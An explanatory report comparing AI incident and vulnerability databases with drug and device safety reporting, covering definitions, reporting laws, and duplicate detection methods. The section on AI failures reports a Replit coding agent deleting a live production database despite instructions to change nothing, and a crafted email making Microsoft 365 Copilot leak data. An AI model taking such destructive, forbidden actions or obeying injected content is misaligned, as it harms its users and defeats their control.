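# Data quality in AI incident and vulnerability databases: lessons from drug and device safety reporting

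## How a harm becomes a database record

An AI incident database catalogues events in which an artificial intelligence system harmed, nearly harmed, or allegedly harmed someone. A vulnerability database lists flaws in software, including AI software, that an attacker could exploit. Researchers, journalists and legislators use both to count harms, spot trends and justify rules. Cataloguing AI incidents is a recent practice. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, dates the start of work on the best-known catalogue, the AI Incident Database, to late 2018 and says aviation's archives of past accidents inspired it.

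Medicines regulators have done comparable work for much longer. After the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children around 1960, governments set up schemes for doctors, patients and manufacturers to report suspected harms from medicines already on sale. This monitoring of medicines and vaccines in use is called pharmacovigilance. Its practitioners learned that the same patient could appear three times, that reports could lack ages and doses, and that two clerks could file the same illness under different headings. They have spent decades measuring such faults and testing ways to fix them. AI databases have the same kinds of faults, but far fewer people have measured them.

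A report is one submission or article that describes a suspected harm or flaw. A record is a database entry made from one or more reports, and it should stand for one case. Most data quality problems arise when people turn reports into records.

### A drug reaction, step by step

Suppose a 70-year-old woman starts a new antibiotic and notices two weeks later that her skin has turned yellow. She has detected the harm. If the drug had injured her liver more mildly, only a blood test would have shown it, and perhaps nobody would have ordered one. The next step is attribution. Her doctor has to suspect the antibiotic, although gallstones, a virus or one of her other medicines could also explain the colour. Suspicion is enough for a report, so some reports name the wrong product. Some reactions also go unreported because nobody thought of the drug.

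The doctor then records the episode in her notes, perhaps as "jaundice, ?drug", with no brand name, dose or start date. Later steps cannot reliably recover details missing from the notes. In the United States, doctors and patients can choose whether to report a drug reaction, but a manufacturer that learns of a serious and unexpected one must report it to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 15 days. Many reactions are never reported to anyone outside the clinic, a problem specialists call under-reporting.

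Suppose the doctor telephones the manufacturer. A case handler there records the call on a structured form, which requires at least an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspect drug and an event. Typing errors can enter the record at this step. The handler also codes the event by choosing a standard name from MedDRA, the dictionary that drug regulators share. "Her skin went yellow" suggests the preferred term *Jaundice*, but a hospital letter in the same file might justify *Drug-induced liver injury*. Either choice is defensible, and an analyst who searches for only one term will miss patients filed under the other.

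By now the patient and the hospital may each have sent in their own report. A person or program must link all the reports about her, or the database will count one patient as three. Matching reports too loosely can merge two patients into one. In the final step, an analyst looks for patterns across the reports. If liver injury appears unusually often alongside this antibiotic, the analyst has a signal, a pattern that suggests a possible new risk and calls for investigation. To calculate a rate, the analyst also needs the exposure, which is how many people took the drug and for how long. Publicity can also distort the pattern, since a news story or a lawsuit may prompt a wave of reports even when harm hasn't increased.

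Where a report goes depends on the product and the country. FAERS, the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System, holds US reports on drugs. VAERS, which the FDA runs jointly with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, does the same for vaccines and accepts reports from anyone. MAUDE is the FDA's database for medical devices. Manufacturers and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries to it, and manufacturers must also report malfunctions that could cause such harm if they recurred. In the European Union, companies and national regulators report to EudraVigilance, which the European Medicines Agency operates. VigiBase, which the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden keeps for the World Health Organization, gathers reports from national centres around the world and held 44 million in January 2026.

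### An AI failure, step by step

In July 2025 a coding agent (a program that writes and runs code for a user) from the software company Replit reportedly deleted a live production database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) opens its catalogue of agent failures with this case. The case passes through the same steps as the yellow skin example.

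Detecting the harm was easy because the data was gone. Harm is much harder to detect when a screening model wrongly rejects a job applicant, who sees only a polite refusal. Attributing the data loss was harder than detecting it. The fault might lie in the agent, the language model underneath it, or the permissions that gave the agent access to live data, and outsiders rarely have the evidence to tell which. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) describe the same difficulty with self-driving cars, where reports of separate crashes often lack the technical detail needed to distinguish one failure from another.

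The best account of such an event is usually in a company's logs and tends to stay there. McGregor points out that detailed writing about harm can surface in a lawsuit, so firms collect complaints and bug reports without calling them incidents. In this case, the customer described the loss on social media and journalists reported it. No AI law that applied at the time in the United States or the European Union required anyone to report the event.

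A volunteer then submits a news article through a web form. An editor decides whether the event fits the database's definition of an incident, then either opens a new record or adds the article to an existing one, following the database's rules for grouping. The editor names the developer, the deployer and the people harmed, as far as the article allows. If an early story gets a detail wrong, the error can remain in the record. Specialists may add more labels later, though often to only part of the collection. In 2024, when the AI Incident Database held more than 750 incidents, Paeth and colleagues counted 214 labeled under a classification scheme for types of harm and 188 under one for technical causes.

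Unknown exposure is a more serious problem for AI incident data than for drug and device reports. A raw count of AI incidents depends on how readily people notice and report harm, how widely they use the systems, and how often a given amount of use leads to harm. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) centers its method on separating these factors and adds that, for most types of AI harm, usage data either do not exist or are not public.

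### The AI databases and how each collects

Anyone may submit a report to the AI Incident Database (AIID), and its guidance encourages people to submit when in doubt. By 2024 its editors had linked more than 3,000 reports to about 750 incidents, and the database has grown considerably since. Its 2026 "About" page lists only two incident editors. A leaderboard there credits the lead editor, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents, compared with 156 for anonymous submitters and 93 for the next named contributor. Having one person do so much of the work probably helps consistency, but it also means that one person's reading habits and working hours shape what the world's main catalogue of AI harms contains.

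The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) uses software to gather news stories, group those that seem to concern the same event, and generate labels for harm, severity, place and the people affected. AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) uses human curators and has a broader scope, covering public controversies as well as harms.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes its incidents from the AIID, so it misses anything the AIID missed. A language model reads the raw AIID reports and assigns each incident a type of risk and a severity of harm across ten categories. The MIT AI Risk Repository, which publishes the tracker, warns that voluntary reporting biases the underlying sample and that the tracker's trends are only indicative. The AIID and AIM both depend on the press, so when they show the same rise, both may be reflecting a single surge in news coverage.

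The newest collection is the Agent Incident Registry, which Kumar and colleagues froze in September 2026 with 487 records. They searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories and court papers, and added a record only if they could fetch a supporting page and quote the words showing that the event happened.

Vulnerability databases have a different origin, in software security. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list (CVE) gives each publicly disclosed software flaw a single identifier, so that everyone can refer to it the same way. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, adds severity scores, affected products and types of weakness to CVE entries. Security workers call this enrichment, and the institute changed its policy on it in 2026. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) applies the CVE idea to flaws in AI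 systems.

### Incident, near miss, hazard, vulnerability

Each database defines what it records differently, so their totals cannot be meaningfully compared until one knows the definitions. The AIID defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property ..." in which an AI system is implicated. The harm need only be alleged, because the editors do not establish the facts themselves. The AIID also counts near misses as incidents, meaning events that would have caused harm but for some lucky circumstance. One of its earliest entries concerns Uber's self-driving cars running red lights.

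A hazard is a situation that could plausibly lead to an incident but has not yet done so. The OECD uses the term, which comes from product safety. The AIID has called much the same thing an "issue", and Paeth and colleagues say they intend to harmonise the two terms. Running a red light without injuring anyone looks like a hazard under the OECD's wording, while the AIID counts it as an incident, so the same event can raise the incident total in one database but not in the other.

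A vulnerability is a flaw in a product that somebody could exploit, whether or not anyone has. In June 2025 researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data without the user clicking on anything malicious. Kumar and colleagues code that case as demonstrated, because no one documented harm to a Copilot customer, and the Replit deletion as realized. Of the 285 records in their registry that come from responsible disclosures by security researchers or from research demonstrations, 5 involve realized harm. Of the 202 that come from attacks observed in the wild or from failures with no attacker, 179 do. The overall share of 38% therefore mainly reflects how many records of each type the curators found, and should not be read as the chance that an agent failure hurts someone.

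### Official reporting channels in December 2026

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes mandatory reporting by organisations, voluntary reporting under official guidelines, and citizen reporting by the public, journalists and watchdogs. The incident databases above depend largely on citizen reporting. Some laws now require reporting, but they cover a small part of the field.

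| Law | Start | Who must report | What | Deadline and recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | 2 August 2025 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | Without undue delay, to the EU AI Office |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 2 August 2026, with the high-risk rules postponed | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | At most 15 days, to national authorities or, for some systems, the AI Office |
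| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours, to the Department of Financial Services |

In the EU, a serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report these incidents. The AI Office gained the power to enforce this duty on 2 August 2026 and sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).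 By late November, the European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Companies whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Article 73 formally applies from the general start date of 2 August 2026, according to the amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. But the 2026 amendments (Council of the European Union, 2026) postpone the rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The postponed rules include those that decide which systems are high-risk, so it is hard to see whom Article 73 binds before December 2027.

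Once the EU AI Act's reporting duty applies, a provider will have to report as soon as a causal link between the system and the harm is reasonably likely. The general limit is 15 days, with a shorter one for deaths. If an organisation using the system cannot reach the provider, which Freshfields explains can mean 24 hours without an answer, that organisation must report instead. Providers that the AI Office supervises directly, such as those that build a system on their own general-purpose model, will instead report to that office. Whether an incident meets the thresholds can be disputed. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be.

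The American laws target catastrophic harm. California's critical safety incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or loss of control of a model, if either leads to death or injury. An analysis for the California State Assembly puts the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The same analysis applies the 15-day reporting deadline to every frontier developer, whereas the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) applies it only to large ones. Davis Polk reads New York's version as giving all frontier developers three days to report, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) contrasts this with California's rule. According to IRMI, a New York report contains the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description,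 and whether internal use of a model was involved. The list lacks fields that an analyst would expect in a drug report, such as a standard code for the type of harm.

Outsiders will see little of this. California's portal accepts confidential submissions from developers and the public, as Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* explains. The state will send its legislature and governor a report that must omit trade secrets and anything that would compromise cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Mengesha and colleagues found no public disclosure requirement in either state's law, and no EU mandate to consolidate the reports or share them publicly. The AI Office must publish its decisions on fines and binding commitments, so an occasional case will become public. FAERS and MAUDE, by contrast, release data on individual cases, which is why outside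 researchers could study the databases' errors.

*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, recommends two tiers of reporting: compulsory reports for a few narrowly defined, severe events, and voluntary reports for everything milder. Legislators have built something like the compulsory tier. For ordinary harms, the nearest substitute for the voluntary tier is still the public databases, whose records come from news coverage.

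### Measuring the quality of records

Studies of both drug and AI databases rely on a few statistics, which one example can explain. Suppose a database holds 100 records, and careful human readers have labeled 20 of them as involving physical injury. Their labels form the reference set, the standard for judging a method. A program flags 25 records as injuries, and 15 of those flags are correct.

Precision is the share of flagged items that are correct, here 15 out of 25, or 60%. Recall is the share of true items that the program found, here 15 out of 20, or 75%. Raising one usually lowers the other, because a program that flags more records will find more injuries but also raise more false alarms. Recall matters more to someone looking for a new danger, while precision matters more to someone about to delete supposed duplicates without checking them.

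The program and the readers also agree on the 70 records that neither marked as an injury, which brings their total agreement to 85%. That figure flatters the program, because injuries are uncommon and much of the agreement would arise by luck. Two labellers who marked 25% and 20% of records at random would both say "injury" 5% of the time (0.25 × 0.20) and both say "no injury" 60% of the time (0.75 × 0.80), for a chance agreement of 65%. Cohen's kappa removes this element:

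kappa = (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.57

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A program that flagged nothing would match the readers on 80 of 100 records, but its kappa would be 0.

Kappa, a measure of agreement between labellers, is informative only if they worked independently. In the Agent Incident Registry, a second person checked all 487 records while looking at the first person's labels, so Kumar and colleagues report no agreement statistic. The MIT AI Risk Repository describes its language model's agreement with expert consensus as comparable to that between two human experts. How reassuring that is depends on how well two experts agree, and they may not agree very well about AI incidents.

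### Where the comparison with medicines is weak

A remedy that works on drug reports may fail on AI reports for reasons unrelated to the remedy.

| | Medicines | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the product | A named substance with a fixed composition, often a batch number | The model can change while the product keeps its name; customers adapt it further |
| Who reports | Manufacturers with trained safety staff, health professionals, patients | Mostly journalists, then volunteers who submit their articles |
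| Vocabulary | One shared dictionary, MedDRA | Several competing schemes, each applied to part of the records |
| A single case | One patient, one or more reactions | One person, a series of crashes or a whole society |
| Exposure | Sales and prescription data give an estimate | Usage figures are seldom public |

Deciding what counts as one case is perhaps the most awkward step. Methods for finding duplicate drug reports compare age, sex, dates, drugs and reactions, which assumes that each report describes a patient, and many AI records don't. Paeth and colleagues give the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Nobody can say exactly when the harm began or ended, and an editor could reasonably record it as one incident or as a separate incident for each family.

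Medical devices are more like AI systems than drugs are. Manufacturers revise them, some are largely software, and a fault may lie in the device, in how a nurse set it up, or in both, much as with the Replit agent and its permissions. Vulnerability databases are an even closer match in how they identify products, because a CVE entry can specify which versions of a program have the flaw. But if a provider hosts a model and changes it without notice, a user may have no version number to report.

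## Duplicate reports in drug safety databases and how they are found

Even a few duplicates, such as three unlinked reports about the woman with jaundice, can mislead an analyst. Norén, Orre and colleagues (2007) note in *Duplicate detection in adverse drug reaction surveillance* that statistical screening can flag a possible problem from just three reports.

### How one patient becomes several reports

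Many duplicates arise because people follow the reporting rules. A patient and her doctor may both report the same reaction. The doctor may write to the FDA and also to the manufacturer, which must then send the FDA its own report. If the doctor calls back a month later with a biopsy result and the case handler opens a new case number, the update looks like a report about a new patient. Janiczak, Tanveer and colleagues at the FDA describe these routes in *An Evaluation of Duplicate Adverse Event Reports Characteristics* (2025). They add that several manufacturers may report the same patient's reaction because they all sell the suspect substance or because the patient was taking several suspect drugs.

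Published case reports also lead to duplicates. Drug companies regularly search the medical literature for articles about harm from their products. *BioDEX* (2023), a study of how to automate this work, reports that experts design the searches around trade names and active substances and try to miss nothing, because a missed report can bring a heavy fine. If a journal article describes a reaction to a common painkiller, every company that sells the painkiller may therefore report the case to the FDA.

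Reports also pass between regulators' databases. Since 2018, under a European Medicines Agency (EMA) pilot scheme, certain companies have had to monitor EudraVigilance for signals about their own medicines. A company that finds a rival's report there may have to send it to the FDA, which may already have it from the rival. Canada publishes its reports online, with much the same result. In their literature review, *Navigating duplication in pharmacovigilance databases*, Kiguba, Isabirye and colleagues (2024) call this copying "replication". Copies in different databases are harmless in themselves, but they become duplicates when several reach the same authority without being linked. Clerical errors and faulty transfers between computer systems also create duplicates.

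### The FDA's study of 2,297 reports

Janiczak and colleagues took their reports from 12 safety reviews that FDA staff completed in 2020. Each review examined a suspected link between a drug or drug class and a particular harm. Two reviewers from a team of four assessed every report, and another person settled their disagreements. The reviewers could read the free-text narratives, which the public version of FAERS leaves out. They classed 901 of the 2,297 reports (39%) as duplicates, in 237 sets. The median set had two reports, but one patient appeared in 21.

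The 901 reports include every report in each duplicate set, even the one an analyst would keep. Keeping one report per set would remove 664 reports and leave 1,633 cases, so surplus copies made up 29% of the sample.

The share of duplicates ranged from none of 101 reports in a review of eye problems with a urology product to 51 of 54 (94%) in a review of heart problems with anti-infectives. One review of pain medicines accounted for 348 of the 901 duplicates, and without it the overall share would fall from 39% to 31%. Competition between manufacturers explains some of the variation, since the three reviews with the highest shares each covered between 33 and 50 marketed products. But a rheumatology review with one product had 31% duplicates, while a diabetes review with 13 products had 15%.

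The duplicates differed from the other reports in ways that fit the causes above. They came more often from outside the United States (82%, compared with 37% of non-duplicates), from another regulator's database (42% against 11%) and from published articles (34% against 11%). They were also more often serious (97% against 83%) and more often came from health professionals (89% against 68%).

The team then checked whether the reports within each set agreed with one another.

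| Field | Sets in which all reports agreed |
|---|---|
| Country | 97% |
| Sex | 94% |
| Age | 89% |
| Suspect products | 70% |
| Other products taken | 62% |
| Outcome | 60% |
| MedDRA preferred terms | 29% |
| All seven fields | 16% |

Preferred terms matched least often, because coders often choose different names for the same illness. Age and sex matched often, partly because the reviewers had filled 120 gaps from the narratives. Without that work, the reports would have agreed on age in 74% of sets and on sex in 82%. Reports also differed on outcome. In 94 of the 222 sets coded as serious, they disagreed on the kind of seriousness, so that one report might list only hospitalisation while another also listed the event as life-threatening. A program that required exact agreement on all seven fields would have found 39 of the 237 sets.

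Comparing the narratives worked better. The team used a language model to convert each narrative into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scored how similar pairs of narratives were, with 1 as the highest possible score. The median score was 0.87 for duplicate pairs and 0.48 for random non-duplicate pairs. A cutoff of 0.72 identified 96% of the duplicate pairs and correctly excluded 94% of the non-duplicate pairs (the specificity).

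Random pairs make the test too easy, however, because they mostly concern different drugs and illnesses. A safety reviewer compares reports about the same drug and harm, which are similar even when they aren't duplicates. When the team drew its pairs from within a single review, the median for non-duplicates rose to 0.67. A cutoff of 0.76 then caught 92% of the duplicates, but specificity fell to 70%. A review of 200 reports contains 19,900 possible pairs, so a false alarm rate of 30% could leave someone with nearly 6,000 pairs to dismiss. Janiczak and colleagues consider the method promising in combination with others, but they think comparing every narrative in FAERS with every other is impractical for now.

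### How common duplicates are

The 39% figure is weak evidence about duplication in FAERS as a whole. Janiczak and colleagues chose the 12 reviews for variety and convenience, not at random, and staff carry out such reviews only after something has raised suspicion about a drug. The researchers describe their sample as enriched and the true extent of duplication in FAERS as unknown. The 39% figure may be high even for FDA reviews. In earlier research that they cite, more than 25% of the reports were duplicates in about a quarter of reviews, compared with half of the reviews in the 2025 sample.

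Kiguba and colleagues screened 22,745 titles and found only five papers that measured how common duplicates are. Their estimates range widely.

| Reports examined | Share that were duplicates |
|---|---|
| VigiBase, 2000–2010, reports with enough detail to check | 2.5% |
| The same, reports with a fatal outcome | 5% |
| The same, reports from published literature | 11% |
| VigiBase, heart inflammation with clozapine, to January 2021 | 8% (287 of 3,572) |
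| FAERS, up to 2000 | 5–20% |
| FAERS, low platelet counts with quinine, 1974–2000 | 20% (28 of 141) |
| FAERS, reports from published literature, early 2021 | 66–87% |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The 2.5% for VigiBase counts suspected duplicates that a program flagged, which nobody had confirmed across the whole database, and it excludes the 49% of reports that had too little detail for the program to judge. Kiguba and colleagues apply that rate to more than 30 million reports to estimate some 750,000 duplicates, which assumes that duplicates are as common among the sparse reports as among the detailed ones. The rate also differed between countries, from 0.7% in Spain and 0.8% in Japan to 15% in Austria and the Czech Republic. Some of that gap could come from how thoroughly each country cleans its data before sending it. The very high figure for literature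 reports in FAERS is easier to interpret, since the law requires many companies to report the same articles.

Outside researchers who download FAERS data usually remove duplicates before analysis, but the usual method catches only records that share a case number. *Pancreatic and biliary safety signals of GLP-1 receptor agonists and tirzepatide*, a study of diabetes and weight-loss drugs, started with 21.6 million records and removed 3.4 million by keeping one per case number. This removes repeated versions of the same case, but if two companies reported the same patient under separate case numbers, both reports remain.

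### Scoring a pair of reports

Many organisations look for duplicates with fixed rules, such as flagging two reports that agree on age, sex, drug and reaction. These rules miss duplicates that differ in one field, and they can produce so many false alarms that staff make mistakes. *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance* (Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation in which overloaded assessors dismissed real duplicates that the rules had found.

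Record linkage instead adds up evidence across fields. Norén and colleagues adapted a version called the hit-miss model for the World Health Organization's database, now VigiBase. It compares two explanations for a pair of reports, that they describe the same case or that they are unrelated. Each field contributes a score for how much better the first explanation fits.

Take one field, such as the suspect drug, and suppose that a share *b* of all reports name a particular drug. Two unrelated reports will both name it with probability *b* × *b*. For two reports of the same patient, let *c* be the chance that an error has crept into the field on at least one of them, which is how true duplicates come to disagree. With probability 1 − *c* there is no error, and both reports name the drug with probability *b*. With probability *c* the model treats the two entries as unrelated, so both name the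 drug only by luck, with probability *b* × *b*. Together these give *b*[1 − *c*(1 − *b*)]. Dividing by the *b* × *b* for unrelated reports shows how many times likelier the match is if the reports are duplicates, and the score is the base-2 logarithm of that ratio:

match score = log2([1 − c(1 − b)] / b)

mismatch score = log2(c)

The mismatch score is simpler because the frequencies of the two values cancel out. These formulas assume that nobody left the field blank, but the full model adjusts for blanks. The scores below use *c* = 0.1.

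| Comparison | Likelihood ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Match on a value found in 1 report in 1,000 | 900 | 9.8 |
| Match on a value found in 1 report in 10 | 9.1 | 3.2 |
| Mismatch | 0.1 | −3.3 |

A match on a rare drug therefore raises the score much more than a match on a common one. A mismatch roughly cancels a match on a common value but offsets only a small part of a match on a rare one. If the fields are independent, their scores can be added. A pair with all three results in the table would score 9.7, meaning that those results are about 820 times more likely for duplicates than for unrelated reports.

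A ratio of 820 is still weak evidence, because duplicates are rare among all possible pairs. Norén and colleagues assumed that 5% of 3 million reports had a duplicate, which gives a random pair about a 1 in 60 million chance of being duplicates. A ratio of 820 raises this only to about 1 in 73,000.

When the team fitted the model to the real database, a match on the United States as the country added 1.0 point, a match on Iceland added 18.5, and a match on aspirin added 4.8. A mismatch on sex subtracted 3.2 points and a mismatch on a drug subtracted 2.3, but a mismatch on a reaction term subtracted only 0.7, because true duplicates often differ on these terms. The FDA found much later that preferred terms agreed in only 29% of sets, which supports the small penalty.

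The model adjusts the simple formula in two ways. First, it adds points for near matches, because ages and dates often differ slightly between true duplicates. Onset dates of 30 December 1999 and 2 January 2000, for example, add about 3 points even though the day, month and year all differ. Second, it subtracts points when the matching items tend to occur together. Doctors often prescribe certain drugs as a pair, and some drugs are known for particular reactions, so a match on both items is weaker evidence of a duplicate than two unrelated matches.

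### Which pairs to compare, and where to draw the line

The 26.9 million drug reports that Barrett and colleagues used form about 360 trillion possible pairs. To cut the work, their program scores a pair only if the two reports share at least one active substance and at least one broad class of reaction, such as disorders of the liver. This method, called blocking, misses any duplicate whose two reports name different drugs or put the reaction in different classes. Norén and colleagues, who used the same kind of blocking, judged that few such pairs would have scored highly enough anyway.

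A blank field scores zero because it gives no evidence either way. This prevents two nearly empty reports from looking like duplicates just because nothing in them conflicts, but it also means the program can't detect duplicates among reports with few details. Because a report can't match another better than it matches itself, the team could identify in advance the reports that would never reach the threshold. When they screened the whole database as of December 2004, they found more than 50,000 suspected duplicates, or 1.8% of the reports, and more than 900,000 reports that were too sparse to match with anything. About half of the American reports were too sparse. Norén and colleagues considered sparse reports a more serious problem than duplicates, since staff can remove confirmed duplicates but no algorithm can supply missing facts.

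They set the threshold at 37.6 points, where they estimated that 95% of flagged pairs would be true duplicates. Changing the assumed rate of duplication would have moved the threshold only slightly, to 39.6 for a rate of 1% and 35.8 for a rate of 20%.

The program did less well in a test on 1,559 Norwegian reports, among which Norway's national centre had marked 19 duplicates. It flagged 17 pairs, of which 12 were on the centre's list, for a precision of 71% and a recall of 63%. Most of the duplicates it missed lacked ages, dates or outcomes.

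The highest-scoring pair in the test was not in the reference set of known duplicates. The recorded ages were 50 and 51, the onset dates were ten days apart, and the two reports had no reaction term in common, but both patients had taken the same six drugs. When the team asked, the Norwegian centre confirmed that two doctors at one hospital had reported the same patient. That raised the precision to at least 76%. It also showed that a reference set made by people can miss duplicates, so that a program's correct matches are counted as errors.

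### The new vigiMatch against the old

The Uppsala Monitoring Centre has used vigiMatch, a descendant of this model, for more than a decade. Its score threshold drifted upwards over time, so the centre replaced it with the average score of known duplicates. Roughly half of the known duplicates would be expected to score below that average, which probably helps explain the low recall in later tests.

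Barrett and colleagues compared this older program, vigiMatch2017, with its replacement, vigiMatch2025. The new program keeps the hit-miss scores but bases them on how often each drug and reaction appears in the country concerned rather than worldwide. It also extracts dates from the free-text narratives and compares all the dates in two reports, whereas the old program used a single onset date. The team trained standard statistical classifiers, one for drugs and one for vaccines, on pairs that people had labelled, to set the weight of each clue. The final score is still a weighted sum, so a reviewer can see which details led the program to flag a pair.

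To measure precision, the team fed random pairs of reports to each program until it had flagged 100. A medical doctor then judged the flagged pairs. The doctor did not know which program had flagged which pair, according to an earlier version of the study, *A Scalable Predictive Modelling Approach to Identifying Duplicate Adverse Event Reports* (Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues, 2025).

| | vigiMatch2017, drugs | vigiMatch2025, drugs | vigiMatch2025, vaccines |
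|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs searched to find 100 suspects | 22.2 billion | 20.5 billion | 3.2 billion |
| Precision | 41% | 54% | 92% |
| Recall, lowest to highest test set | 24–53% | 40–86% | 80–85% |

Nobody can build a reference set for this task by sampling pairs of reports at random, because true duplicates are too rare. The better drug program searched 20 billion pairs and found only 54 true duplicates.

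With 100 pairs per program, each precision figure for drugs has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, so the improvement from 41% to 54% is likely but not certain. The judgments were also not clear-cut, as a second person who labelled the same pairs agreed with the doctor at a kappa of 0.67. Many of the false alarms were pairs of reports that were related but did not describe the same case. Sampling pairs also gives large sets of duplicates extra weight, since a patient with 21 reports produces 210 pairs and a patient with two produces one.

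To measure recall, the team used known duplicates from its own files and from regulators in the United States, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom. One of the American sets came from the same 12 reviews that Janiczak and colleagues studied, although the team could trace only 131 of its pairs in VigiBase. The new drug program had higher recall than the old one on every set. Case identifiers had revealed most of the European pairs, and the new program also uses those identifiers, which could have given it an unfair advantage. It still had higher recall on every set when the team hid the identifiers.

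No program could reach 100% on these tests. National centres remove some details before sending reports to VigiBase, so some of the confirmed duplicates no longer contain enough information for even a human reader to recognise them.

The 92% precision for vaccines does not cover COVID-19 vaccines. Barrett and colleagues excluded all reports on them because there were so many and their pattern was unusual. The figure may not hold for a future mass vaccination campaign, in which millions of similar people receive the same product within a few months.

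### When real cases disappear

Missed duplicates inflate report counts, and false matches can lead to the deletion of a real patient's report. Barrett and colleagues ran both programs on every report from three countries where they could check all possible pairs. In one African country with 19,042 reports, removing those the old program flagged as duplicates would have deleted 5,679, or 30%. The doctor examined 15 of the 42,933 pairs it flagged there and found no duplicates.

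| | African country A | African country B | European country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 19,042 | 4,363 | 1,004 |
| Removed by vigiMatch2017 | 5,679 | 860 | 28 |
| Duplicates in 15 sampled pairs | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Removed by vigiMatch2025 | 286 | 120 | 17 |
| Duplicates in 15 sampled pairs | 6 | 13 | 6 |

Finding no duplicates in a sample of only 15 pairs is compatible with a true precision of up to about 20%, but even at 20%, most of the matches would be wrong.

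This can happen because the hit-miss formula gives more points for a match on a rarer drug. Suppose that a drug appears in one report in 10,000 worldwide but in one report in five from a country that is distributing it to whole communities. With *c* at 0.1, the old program would give a match on that drug 13.1 points, while the new program, which uses the country's own frequency, would give it 2.2. In a mass treatment campaign, many patients also share an age group, a treatment date and a typical reaction, so reports about different people can look like duplicates. For similar reasons, the old program produced so many false alarms on vaccine reports that the Uppsala Monitoring Centre stopped using it on them.

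Some reports of different cases are so similar that no scoring system could tell them apart using only the coded fields. In the Norwegian test, the program flagged three reports from one dentist that listed the same drug, reaction and onset date but concerned different patients, aged 8, 18 and 29. Two unrelated reactions in one patient may also lead to two legitimate reports that agree on almost everything else. Conversely, two reports of the same case can look quite different when a drug taken during pregnancy harms the baby, because one report may give the mother's age and sex and the other the baby's.

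The results also depend on how a program combines matching pairs into groups. In the 2007 work, a report joined a group if it matched any one member, so a chain of near matches could group reports that did not resemble each other. Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Deduplication through vigiMatch* describes a stricter rule, under which every report in a group must match every other. Users of the centre's analysis software can exclude suspected duplicates, in which case the software keeps the most complete report from each group. The centre advises care with data from mass drug campaigns, such as those against tuberculosis.

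Keeping the most complete report is sensible, but Janiczak and colleagues know of no published research that compares it with alternatives such as keeping the earliest report or merging all of them. The choice can affect the result, because one report in a set of duplicates sometimes contains a crucial fact that the others lack. Janiczak and colleagues think that, for statistics, removing duplicates imperfectly is probably better than not removing them. When the aim is to judge whether a drug caused a particular harm, they want a person to check each duplicate and combine the details. According to Kiguba and colleagues, European guidance recommends a master report that lists the reference numbers of the reports it is based on. Those reports stay in the database, so staff can undo a mistaken merge.

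The FDA now applies its own program for finding duplicates to all past and incoming FAERS reports, according to an inventory of AI uses from HHS, its parent department. That program also uses record linkage, drawing on clinical details from the narratives as well as the coded fields.

### Preventing duplicates at the source

Duplicates would be much easier to handle if each case always kept the same number. The international format for electronic safety reports has a field for a worldwide unique case number, which senders should leave unchanged when they pass the report on. Kiguba and colleagues recommend that every database use this number as the main case identifier.

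In VigiBase, one field in the report format records the number that a case had in an earlier transmission. If it matches the number on a different report, the two should describe the same case, but in a preliminary check, Barrett and colleagues estimated that such links had a precision of only 0.76. Some senders use plain numbers, which can coincide by chance, so the team accepted only identifiers that began with a country prefix such as "DE-", which left about 65,000 linked pairs. In the precision test of vigiMatch2025, identifiers linked one of the 100 flagged drug pairs and four of the 100 flagged vaccine pairs. All five were true duplicates, and the program would have found them without the identifiers.

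When two companies independently find the same journal article, each will open its own case, so even perfect handling of case numbers would not prevent the duplicates. A full reference to the article would at least let a regulator spot the overlap, and Janiczak and colleagues note that draft international guidance calls for one in a standard format.

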